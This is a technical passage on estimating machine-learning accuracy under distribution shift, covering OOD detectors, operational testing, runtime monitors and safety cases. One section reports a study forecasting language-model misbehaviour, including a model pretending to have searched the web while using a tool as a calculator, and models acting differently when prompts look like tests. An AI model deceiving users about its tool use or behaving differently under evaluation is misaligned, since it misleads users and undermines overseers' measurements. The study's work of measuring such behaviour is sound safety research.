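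| Cause of the change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, each method did worse than simply assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as whether a database lookup succeeded, to find out what went wrong. Their method, counterfactual model testing, reproduces the fault on old labelled data, reweights the data to resemble the current subscribers, and measures the model's performance. With missing data, the error in the estimated F1 score for cancellations was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting alone. But for loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than their method, 2.9 points compared with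 3.4.

These tests used simulated faults, and the researchers assumed that someone had already identified each fault. In a 12-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons that weren't in the records. The method is meant for use at runtime, after a fault has occurred. It does better than the alternatives mainly because it is given information about the cause that the inputs don't contain.

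### Why no method works for every shift

Better statistics can't solve this problem. In a task with two possible labels, two worlds could have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled inputs from the new domain, but opposite correct labels for every new input. A network gives the same answers in both worlds, so if its accuracy on the new domain is 0.9 in one, it is 0.1 in the other. Any method of estimating accuracy would have the same data to work from in both worlds, so it couldn't determine which figure is correct.

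Any method that uses only the source data, the network and the unlabelled inputs must give the same estimate $e$ in both worlds. The two accuracies are 0.8 apart, so

$$|e - 0.9| + |e - 0.1| \ge 0.8$$

and the estimate is off by at least 0.4 in one of the worlds. The safest choice is 0.5, which is off by exactly 0.4 in both. An estimate of 0.85 would be very good in the first world and off by 0.75 in the second.

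The argument also works for changes smaller than complete reversal. If the unlabelled data don't determine whether the network is right about a share $s$ of the new inputs, its accuracy could lie anywhere in a range of width $s$, so any estimate could be off by at least $s/2$. For example, if infrared pictures make up 30% of the pictures at a new site, and the network could be right about anywhere from none to all of them, any estimate of its accuracy could be off by at least 15 percentage points.

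Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the new data can be determined only if the source data and the unlabelled inputs determine the new relation between inputs and labels, $Q(y \mid x)$. Someone who could work out the accuracy of every possible classifier could change a classifier's answer for one small group of inputs and see whether its accuracy went up. Repeating this for every group would reveal all the correct labels. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

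Knowing that the shift is one of the standard kinds doesn't help much. Suppose a network recognises 90% of coyotes and wrongly answers "coyote" for 30% of other pictures. If half of the old pictures show coyotes, the network is right on 80% of the old pictures and answers "coyote" for 60% of them. At a new site, the developer can see only that it answers "coyote" for 84% of the pictures.

Under label shift, the new share of coyotes, $\pi$, satisfies $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.84$, so 90% of the new pictures show coyotes. The accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7$, or 88%.

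The shift could instead be a covariate shift in which each answer is as reliable as before. On the old pictures, the network was right in 75% of the cases where it answered "coyote" and in 87.5% of the others, so its accuracy on the new ones would be $0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.875$, or 77%. The developer sees the same data in both cases but the accuracy differs, so a method that estimates it correctly for one kind of shift will be wrong for the other.

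### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Ben-David and colleagues published a well-known bound on the error in a new domain in 2010. It applies to problems with two classes. Let $\varepsilon_P(h)$ and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ be the errors of a network $h$ on the old and new data, and let $H$ be the set of all networks under consideration. Then

$$\varepsilon_Q(f) \le \varepsilon_P(f) + D + \lambda$$

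$$D = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_P[h \ne h'] - \Pr_Q[h \ne h']\right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h\in H}\left[\varepsilon_P(h) + \varepsilon_Q(h)\right]$$

The term $D$ is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often any two networks in $H$ disagree. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single network in $H$ achieves on the two domains.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the network that attains $\lambda$. If $f$ is wrong about a new input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_Q(f)$ is at most $\varepsilon_Q(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate on the new data. That rate is at most $D$ higher than their disagreement rate on the old data. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree at most $\varepsilon_P(f) + \varepsilon_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

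Developers can measure $\varepsilon_P(f)$ with labelled ID data. In principle, they can estimate $D$ from unlabelled samples of both domains, because it depends only on how often networks disagree. But for large networks, $D$ may be close to 1, since there are probably two that agree on almost all the old images and disagree on almost all the new ones. The bound would then be useless, because it would only guarantee an error of at most 100%.

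Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain. Suppose the new inputs are distributed exactly like the old ones, so $D$ is 0. If the labels also follow the old rule, a good network makes few errors on either domain and $\lambda$ is small. If the labels are reversed, every network is right about a new input exactly when it would have been wrong about the same input in the old data, so its two error rates add up to 1. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and the bound again allows any error rate.

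People who use the bound often assume that some network could do well on both domains, which would make $\lambda$ small. This is plausible for photographs that humans can easily label in both domains. Even then, the bound gives only a maximum for the error. With $\varepsilon_P(f) = 0.1$, $D = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the network's accuracy on the new data is at least 55%, but it could be 95%.

### What assumptions buy

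Covariate shift removes the two-worlds problem if every kind of input in the new domain also occurs in the old one. The old labelled data then reveal the rule from input to label in the new domain as well. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probability densities of input $x$ in the old and new data, the accuracy is

$$A_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\right]$$

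where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the network is right and 0 otherwise. This is importance weighting, and it extends the reweighting of day and night images to inputs of every kind. It works for any network, whether or not the network is well calibrated. The difficulty is to estimate the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ for something as complicated as a photograph. If some ratios are very large, a few old images also determine most of the result.

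Developers can also estimate accuracy under label shift. They can often work out the new label frequencies from the network's answers, as in the coyote example, and then weight the accuracy on each class by those frequencies. This method requires that the new domain contain no new classes.

The other methods rest on assumptions that are harder to justify in advance. ATC assumes that confident mistakes will remain as common as hesitant correct answers, agreement assumes that the networks make different mistakes, and regression assumes that the real shift behaves like the simulated ones. Developers can check such an assumption on labeled domains by withholding each one in turn and comparing the estimate with the true accuracy. Even if the estimates are accurate on those domains, they may not be on a new one.

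Overlap between the domains is the condition most likely to fail on truly new data. If a new hospital uses a stain absent from the training slides, $p(x)$ is zero or nearly zero for all of the hospital's slides, so there are no old images to reweight. The labels may well follow the same rule as before, but we can't tell from the old data whether the network has learned that rule for slides with the new stain.

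## Why does a design-time estimate not give the accuracy at runtime?

Even if the developers measure the network's accuracy on labelled slides with the new stain, they still won't know how accurate it will be in use. That also depends on what proportion of the slides it receives will have the new stain.

Let $p$ be the shift incidence, the share of runtime inputs that are out of distribution. The accuracy at runtime is then

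$$A_{run} = (1-p)\,A_{ID} + p\,A_{OOD}$$

The reweighting formula for day and night images also applies to familiar and new inputs. On the Caltech camera traps, the classifier of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues was 91% accurate at known cameras and 31% accurate at new ones. Its accuracy at runtime would be 88% if 5% of the images came from new cameras, 79% if 20% did, and 61% if half did.

At design time, developers know neither $p$ nor which shifts will occur, and $A_{OOD}$ depends on the shifts. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also trained a network to outline polyps (growths in the bowel) in colonoscopy images. They counted an outline as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the true one was above 0.5. The network was 87% accurate on images from its training source and 74%, 71% and 33% accurate on three other collections. If half of the images at runtime resemble one of these three collections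 and the rest resemble the training source, the network's accuracy could be from 60% to 80%, depending on the collection.

The incidence of OOD data and the network's accuracy on it also change over time, and they may change together. Suppose a camera-trap classifier is always 90% accurate on familiar images. In summer, 10% of the images are OOD and it gets 70% of those right. In winter, 50% are OOD and it gets 30% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 88% in summer and 60% in winter, or 74% over the year if both seasons bring the same number of images. Using the average incidence (30%) and the average OOD accuracy (50%) would give an estimate of 78%. This is too high because most of the OOD images arrive in winter, when the network is less accurate on them.

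### Counting new inputs with an imperfect detector

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate $p$ during use, without labels, from the alarms of an OOD detector. They combine this estimate with the two accuracies measured before deployment.

The share of inputs that set off an alarm isn't $p$ itself, because the detector misses some new inputs and flags some familiar ones. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of new inputs that it flags, and TNR (the true-negative rate) the share of familiar inputs that it leaves alone. The expected share of alarms is

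$$t = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + (1-\mathrm{TNR})(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect screening tests:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{t-(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}$$

For example, if a detector with a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.93 flags 15% of the inputs, the estimated incidence is (0.15 − 0.07) / 0.78, or about 10%. This is consistent with the flag rate, because if 100 of 1,000 inputs are new, the detector flags 85 of them and 63 of the 900 familiar ones, for a total of 148. With the camera-trap accuracies, an incidence of 10% gives an accuracy of 85%. A developer who used 15% as the incidence would get 82%.

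Dividing by TPR + TNR − 1 magnifies random variation in the alarms. When 15 of 100 inputs raise an alarm, the standard error of $\hat{p}$ is about 5 percentage points for this detector, but it would be about 16 points if TPR and TNR added up to only 1.22. A longer window of inputs reduces this noise but delays the response to a change in incidence. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a short window for a system that has to stop as soon as the risk is too high, and a long one for judging whether the system is worth using.

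### Tests on simulated deployments

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues arrange the probabilities in an event tree, a diagram that engineers in fields such as nuclear safety use to trace the consequences of an event. In the simplest tree, an input is either familiar or new, and the network is then either right or wrong. Multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding the products for the paths that end in a right answer, gives the mixture formula. A longer tree adds a branch for whether the detector flags the input, so it can represent a system that passes flagged inputs to a person.

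The study by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2026) covers five datasets. They trained a network on one part of each dataset and treated the other parts as out of distribution. They compared six detectors, but only five on the polyp dataset. Some use the network's output probabilities, one uses the distance to the nearest training image, and one uses a separate generative model. The last column gives the best detector's balanced accuracy, which is the mean of its TPR and TNR.

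| Dataset | ID accuracy | Accuracy on each OOD part | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech camera traps | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Objects in other contexts (NICO++) | 0.94 | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Office objects, other cameras (Office-31) | 0.39 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Household objects, other kinds of picture (Office-Home) | 0.40 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Polyps, other collections | 0.87 | 0.33, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.75 |

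No detector was best on every dataset. The generative model had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on Office-31 but only 0.52 on NICO++, which is close to random guessing. The main analyses use the best detector for each dataset. A developer can't make this choice without examples of the shifts that will occur, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

To simulate a deployment, they built a stream of batches of 1 to 64 images, in which each batch had a fixed probability of being replaced with OOD images. They compared the estimated accuracy over the stream with the true accuracy. Their baseline was to assume that the network is always as accurate as on its ID validation data.

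The reported average errors are typically between 0.01 and 0.1, or 1 to 10 percentage points. The estimates were often at least ten times closer to the truth than the baseline at high incidences, but were usually no better than it at low incidences.

The baseline is easy to beat when shifts are common, because its error is roughly $p(A_{ID}-A_{OOD})$. On the camera traps, this error is 30 points when half the images are new, but only 3 points when 5% are new. Another method would then need an error below 3 points to improve on the baseline, so a detector may not improve the estimate for a developer who expects few shifts.

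The meaning of "accuracy" also changes with batch size. For batches of more than one image, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues count a whole batch as correct if its accuracy is at least as high as that of the worst 1% of ID batches, so about 99% of ID batches count as correct. The resulting accuracy measures how often the network performs normally, not the share of images it gets right.

### Sources of error

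If the developers know the ID accuracy exactly, the error of the estimate has two parts:

$$\hat{A}_{run} - A_{run} = (p-\hat{p})(A_{ID}-\hat{A}_{OOD}) + p\,(\hat{A}_{OOD}-A_{OOD})$$

The first part of the error comes from using the wrong incidence. In tests with artificial detectors of varying quality, those with a balanced accuracy above about 0.75 typically gave an incidence within 0.1 of the true one. On the camera traps, an error of 0.1 in the incidence changes the estimated accuracy by 6 points.

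The correction assumes that TPR and TNR stay the same, but a detector may miss a kind of shift that was absent from its calibration data. Suppose 30% of the images at a site are new, and the detector with a TPR of 0.85 detects only 40% of them. It flags about 17% of all images, from which the formula gives an incidence of 13% instead of 30%. With the camera-trap accuracies, the developer would estimate an accuracy of 83% when it is 73%.

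The second part of the error comes from using one accuracy for all OOD data. Suppose a developer calibrates the polyp network on a collection where it is 71% accurate, but the new images resemble a collection where it is 33% accurate. If half the images are new, the estimate is 19 points too high even with a perfect detector. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found larger errors on the polyp data and Office-Home for this reason. They suggest replacing the single OOD branch with several branches for different levels of expected accuracy.

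Developers who have no labelled OOD set can make one by adding noise to ordinary images. The estimate then has the same weakness as regression on simulated shifts, because the noise may lower accuracy less than the real shift does.

They also assumed that every batch is either entirely new or entirely familiar. This assumption is reasonable for video, where fog affects many frames in a row, but not for a server that receives images from many hospitals at once. With mixed batches, the errors were much larger, and examining one image at a time worked better than nearly all the larger batch sizes.

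### When the network costs more than it saves

How accurate a system needs to be depends on its use, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also attach a cost to each outcome in the tree. In their illustrative costs for polyp detection, based on US figures, a correct detection costs \$635, the price of the examination, and a missed polyp costs \$6,735. Having a clinician examine every patient's images would cost about \$1,925 per patient.

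Without a detector, the average cost per patient is $6{,}735 - 6{,}100\,A_{run}$ dollars. The network therefore has to be at least 79% accurate to be cheaper than a clinician, and its ID accuracy is 87%. If the new images resemble the hardest of the three collections, the network stops being cheaper when their incidence reaches about 15%, but if they resemble the easiest, it stays cheaper up to about 63%.

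In the simulation, the network without a detector cost more than a clinician once the incidence of shifts reached about 0.4, while a system that sent flagged images to a clinician stayed cheaper up to about 0.9. Improving the detector reduced the cost more than the same improvement in the network would have. However, the estimates for the system without a detector were much too low when shifts were common, which is when a hospital would most need the warning.

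### Must a test set represent everything?

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues doubt that testing before deployment can ever be enough. They argue that choosing test inputs that represent the full variety of a deployment requires an accurate model of all possible inputs. They claim that building this model is as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly, and support this claim with two citations rather than a proof.

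Estimating average accuracy doesn't require a model of the input distribution. A camera at a new site already takes representative pictures of that site. If the network is 80% accurate and someone labels 200 of these pictures at random, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 2.8 percentage points, regardless of how many pixels each picture has. Building a classifier that works on every input can also be easier than modelling the inputs. For example, a program can sort any photograph correctly as bright or dark, even if its programmer doesn't know how to generate realistic photographs.

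The claim is more plausible for developers who have no real inputs and have to invent them, and for rare conditions. If one picture in 1,000 shows a certain condition, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. Such a sample can estimate average accuracy well but will probably give no information about accuracy under that condition.

Software engineers have long used operational testing to estimate how often an ordinary program will fail for its users. They write an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of use, and sample test cases according to it. The share of test cases that fail is the estimate. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) traces operational testing to older methods such as Cleanroom software engineering.

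An operational profile for a DNN would give the expected frequency of each camera, season and kind of weather, including the shift incidence. Developers could base it on data from an earlier version of the product, a pilot installation or a customer's archive. If the users then install the system somewhere else, the profile is wrong, and so is the estimate. Developers who sample from real use don't have to model the inputs, but they still have to predict which inputs the system will receive.

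### Estimating accuracy while looking for errors

Random sampling is inefficient for finding mistakes. If a network is 99% accurate, it will misclassify about two of 200 random images, which is too few for developers to learn much about what went wrong. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) therefore introduces DeepEST, which selects more of the images that the network is likely to get wrong and then corrects the accuracy estimate for this uneven selection.

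The correction works by giving less weight to the images that were more likely to enter the sample. In a simple version, each of $N$ images has a probability $\pi_i$ of selection at every draw, and $z_i$ is 1 if the network is wrong about image $i$ and 0 otherwise. After $n$ draws, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the network has low confidence on 100 of 1,000 images. A tester draws 100 times from these and 100 times from the other 900, and finds 40 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The network is wrong on 21% of the sample, but the formula gives 40% of 100 plus 2% of 900, or 58 errors in 1,000 images, so the estimated accuracy is 94.2%. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 12 errors instead of 42.

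DeepEST also adapts its sampling to the images it has already picked. It picks the first image at random. For each later image, it has an 80% chance of using a weighted draw and a 20% chance of picking at random. The weighted draw favours suspicious images once the sample contains some. One version of DeepEST treats images as suspicious when the network's confidence is low. Another combines confidence with the distance between the image and the training data in the network's activations.

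The researchers compared DeepEST with random sampling on five networks, with 200 labelled images per sample and 30 repetitions. In the table, a relative precision of 2 means that the DeepEST estimate had half the mean squared error of the random sampling estimate.

| Data | True accuracy | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: combined |
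|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network | 99.1% | 2 | 45 | 12 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Digits, second network | 98.7% | 3 | 65 | 24 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, first network | 93.6% | 13 | 85 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 80.7% | 38 | 106 | 71 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57 | 131 | 109 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The confidence version found the most errors but estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling on all five networks. The combined version was more precise on three of them, including both digit networks, where errors were rarest. These ratios are rough because they come from only 30 repetitions. But a developer who only wants to estimate accuracy can reasonably use a random sample, as long as it isn't tiny. For the first digit network, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no errors and so gave an estimate of 100%.

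The later DeepSample project compares eight sampling methods, including DeepEST and five new ones. Some of the new methods group images with similar confidence, then decide how many to label from each group. The new methods did better than the older ones in almost all the tests. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) applies the same idea after release by sampling and labelling inputs that developers recorded during use.

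The "operational" images in the DeepEST experiments come from the ordinary test sets of the digit and CIFAR collections. The experiments therefore show how well a small sample estimates accuracy on a larger set, but not how accurate the estimate remains when conditions change. Guerriero and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too high if conditions drift.

Labelling a random sample is still one of the best ways to estimate accuracy over a given period of use. With 200 labelled inputs and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate is off by about 2 percentage points on average, near the lower end of the range of errors that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report for their detectors. But someone has to label a new sample whenever conditions change, whereas a detector runs continuously.

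### New inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue against using an OOD detector to catch a network's errors. Accuracy is lower on new inputs, but the detector doesn't judge the network's answers. The camera-trap accuracies illustrate the problem. If 20% of 1,000 images are new, the expected results are as follows.

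| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 800 familiar images | 728 | 72 |
| 200 new images | 62 | 138 |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 200 new images. Those include 138 of the 210 errors, or 66%, and 62 correct answers. If only 5% of the images are new, the detector catches 29% of the errors, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues tested this with two network designs on 27 OOD datasets, which included images of unknown classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image. Even with unknown classes, where the network can't classify any OOD image correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

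Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that those best at recognising new data weren't always the best at catching errors. They therefore recommend judging a runtime monitor by the errors it catches, which developers can measure on any labelled dataset.

They also show how unclear the term "out of distribution" is for a single image. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the images become new. If developers count the slightly brightened images as new, both the incidence $p$ and the OOD accuracy $A_{OOD}$ in the mixture formula go up, while the accuracy at runtime stays the same. An incidence of 10% therefore means little on its own, and developers have to measure $A_{OOD}$ on the same kinds of images that the detector counts as new.

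### Monitors that predict accuracy

Another option is to train the monitor on the network's performance from the start. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs:

1. They added five levels of haze and five levels of blur, including none, to 4,110 images in every combination. This gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total.
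2. They measured the network's accuracy on each dataset.
3. They sorted the datasets into three bands. Above 70% accuracy, the car drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its speed. Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a person.
4. They trained a second network to predict the band from a single image.

Fifteen datasets fell into the top band, seven into the middle band and three into the lowest. The monitor predicted the right band for 92% of its test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always predicted the top band.

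This monitor can ignore a light haze that the sign reader handles well, while an OOD detector might flag it. Its bands also allow a finer estimate than a single OOD accuracy. Suppose it places 80% of a day's images in the top band, 15% in the middle and 5% in the lowest, and the network's average accuracy in these bands is 90%, 55% and 25%. The estimated accuracy for the day is then 81.5%. This calculation is close to the extension that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest for their tree.

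But the monitor predicts how accurate the network is in certain conditions, not whether it is wrong about a particular sign. If the network confuses two speed limits on a clear day, the monitor will still choose the top band. Vardal and colleagues also tested it only on the haze and blur they had trained it on. They shuffled the altered images before splitting them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both training and test data. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in real fog, or with a sign half covered in snow.

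### A forecast checked after release

The tests of the event tree used streams built from existing datasets. A stronger test is to publish or freeze a forecast before release and compare it with what happens in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did something close to this for OpenAI's language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often a model would misbehave, for example by producing sexual content or deceiving a user about its use of tools, rather than how accurate it would be.

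Researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with it. Their analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the measured rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release.

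This is similar to operational testing, except that the operational profile comes from an earlier product. Across three models, the forecast and measured rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Williams and colleagues also compared the method with an older test made of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the new method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the older test.

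For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was a harder baseline to beat. The forecasts were better than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the forecasts were better for eight of those. The ID-accuracy baseline of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also assumes no change, and is likewise hard to beat when little changes.

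The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which should have removed any errors caused by the wrong mix of conversations. They found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as the way the tools worked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of conversations may have mattered less here because both models served the same product, so the same can't be assumed for a tumour detector that moves to a new hospital.

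Language models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. When asked to judge transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations. The simulation therefore largely avoids this source of error.

The comparison is limited because the same kind of grader produced the forecasts and the measurements, so any misbehaviour that it fails to detect is missing from both. The data also exclude business customers and conversations with attached files.

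Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A sample from either source can miss rare misbehaviours. OpenAI calculates that a misbehaviour occurring in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000, so finding no cases in a sample of that size doesn't rule out a slightly lower rate.

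Even a measured rate may change during deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models. Changes to the models' instructions during deployment may partly explain this. The researchers suggest forecasting from only the most recent conversations, since these are likely to resemble the ones the new model will receive.

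## What can a safety case claim on the strength of such an estimate?

A safety case needs approval before deployment, so its argument relies largely on design-time estimates. An accuracy figure alone can't show that a system is acceptably safe, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

### Where the accuracy figure enters

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers templates for the safety argument and a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS covers six stages: deciding the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations specific to healthcare.

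Hodge and colleagues describe a similar lifecycle, in which accuracy on new data matters at several points. The table shows how this lifecycle applies to a mobile robot from *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024). The robot travels between waypoints in a setting such as a warehouse. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on course to collide with another moving machine.

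| Part of the safety case | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The robot completes its journey without a collision with a probability of at least 0.9 |
| Component requirement | The network recognises at least a stated share of collision courses |
| Test evidence | The share it recognises on test data, including data from conditions absent from training |
| Assumptions about the ODD | How often other machines are nearby, how they move, what the sensors can see |
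| Monitoring after release | Checks that these assumptions still hold, and a plan for what to do if they don't |

Hodge and colleagues want the data to be complete, meaning that they cover the intended ODD. A simulated OOD set can reveal gaps in the training data's coverage. Testers independent of the developers then verify the network. If it fails, the developers collect more data or redefine the component requirement. A lower requirement is acceptable only if the rest of the system can tolerate the extra errors, and a corrected network needs a fresh test set.

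The monitor needs its own requirements. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable ones, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers can't test whether a detector is "robust".

### From accuracy to risk

To get from the network's accuracy to the chance of a collision, Calinescu and colleagues developed DeepDECS, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on test data that represent the ODD, and count how often it gives each answer for each true class. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
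2. Divide each count by the number of inputs in the true class, which gives the probability of each answer.
3. Insert these probabilities into a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities. The original chain assumes that the network is always right.
4. Try many controllers, which are rules for when to wait and when to proceed. For each one, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of a collision and the expected journey time.
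5. Discard the controllers that break a requirement, and keep those that no other controller beats on both safety and speed.

In the robot's test set, the network recognised 5,088 of 5,621 collision courses, or 91%. It classified 78% of the 43,379 other cases correctly. The model assumes that another machine is nearby 80% of the times the robot looks, and that the robot is on a collision course in 25% of those cases.

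A simplified version of the calculation shows what an error in the estimate does. Suppose that the robot waits and looks again whenever the network predicts a collision, and otherwise proceeds. If $a$ is the share of collision courses that the network recognises, the chance of a collision at one waypoint is

$$q = \frac{0.2(1-a)}{0.2(1-a) + 0.668}$$

The 0.2 is the chance that a machine is nearby and on a collision course (0.8 × 0.25). The 0.668 is the chance that the robot proceeds safely, either because no machine is nearby (also 0.2) or because the network correctly reports a clear path (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.78). If a journey has three such waypoints and the errors are independent, the probability that the robot completes it without a collision is $(1-q)^3$.

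| Collision courses recognised | Collision at one waypoint | Journey without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5% | 95.6% |
| 91% | 2.6% | 92.3% |
| 86% | 4.0% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 84.0% |

If the developers measure 91% but the true figure is 86%, the risk at each waypoint is about one and a half times what they calculated, and the robot misses its requirement of 90%. Solving the formula for $a$ gives the component requirement that the network recognise at least 88.1% of collision courses.

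Overall accuracy would be the wrong figure to put in this safety case. Collision courses make up a quarter of the cases, so a five-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by only 1.25 points. The same drop on the other cases lowers it by 3.75 points but raises the risk at a waypoint only from 2.6% to 2.7%, because the robot mostly waits more often.

The claim can also fail when the accuracy estimate is exactly right. If 35% of the nearby machines are on a collision course instead of 25%, the risk at each waypoint rises to 4.0%, the same increase that the five-point error causes.

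An average can hide dangerous conditions too. Suppose the network recognises 95% of collision courses on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth, when the air is dusty. The average is still 91%, but on dusty days the robot completes only 68% of its journeys without a collision. A safety case therefore has to state whether its requirement applies on average over the ODD or in each condition within it.

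DeepDECS can reduce the risk by treating some answers as more reliable than others. For example, it checks whether the network's confidence is at least 80%. In the robot's test set, 0.7% of the "clear path" answers that passed this check were wrong, compared with 4.0% of those that failed it. A controller can proceed when a "clear path" answer passes the check and wait when it fails.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that their method converts the probabilities correctly, assuming that the test data represent the ODD. Their robot's training and test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment doesn't test that assumption. They acknowledge that the guarantees apply only to the assumed ODD, and give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in snow.

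### Intervals instead of single values

Using an interval for each probability allows for some of this uncertainty. The model checker then finds the worst result that any values within the intervals could produce. In the robot example, if the developers know only that the network recognises between 80% and 95% of collision courses, the chance of a journey without a collision is between 84% and 96%, so they can't claim 90%.

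In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build deliberately pessimistic models of this kind. They study a car that brakes when its network detects an obstacle. The chance of detection depends on the distance to the obstacle, so they divide the distances into bins and compute an interval for each bin in two steps.

The first step is to calculate a confidence interval for each bin's average detection rate. All the intervals must be correct at once, so each needs a higher confidence level than the overall result. With 40 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs 99.875%. The second step widens the intervals, because the detection rate may differ between the two ends of a bin. Fitting a smooth curve to all the data gives an estimate of this difference.

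The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 181,000 images from 500 approaches to a parked car. In a further 500 runs with the braking system on, the car crashed 330 times. The pessimistic model always gave a range that contained the true probability of safe braking, and the model with single values never did, whatever the width of the bins.

The resulting estimate is less precise. In a simpler test with an artificial detector, wide bins led to very wide ranges, but narrow bins contain fewer images each. The intervals may still be too narrow, because successive images from the same approach are not independent.

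More importantly, these intervals cover sampling error and variation within a bin, but not new conditions. For the robot, a 95% confidence interval around the 91% would extend only about 0.8 points either way. If the network recognised 86% of collision courses in a new warehouse, that rate would be far outside the interval. All of Cleaveland and colleagues' images showed the same model of car in the same simulator, so their results don't show how well the method works with unfamiliar obstacles.

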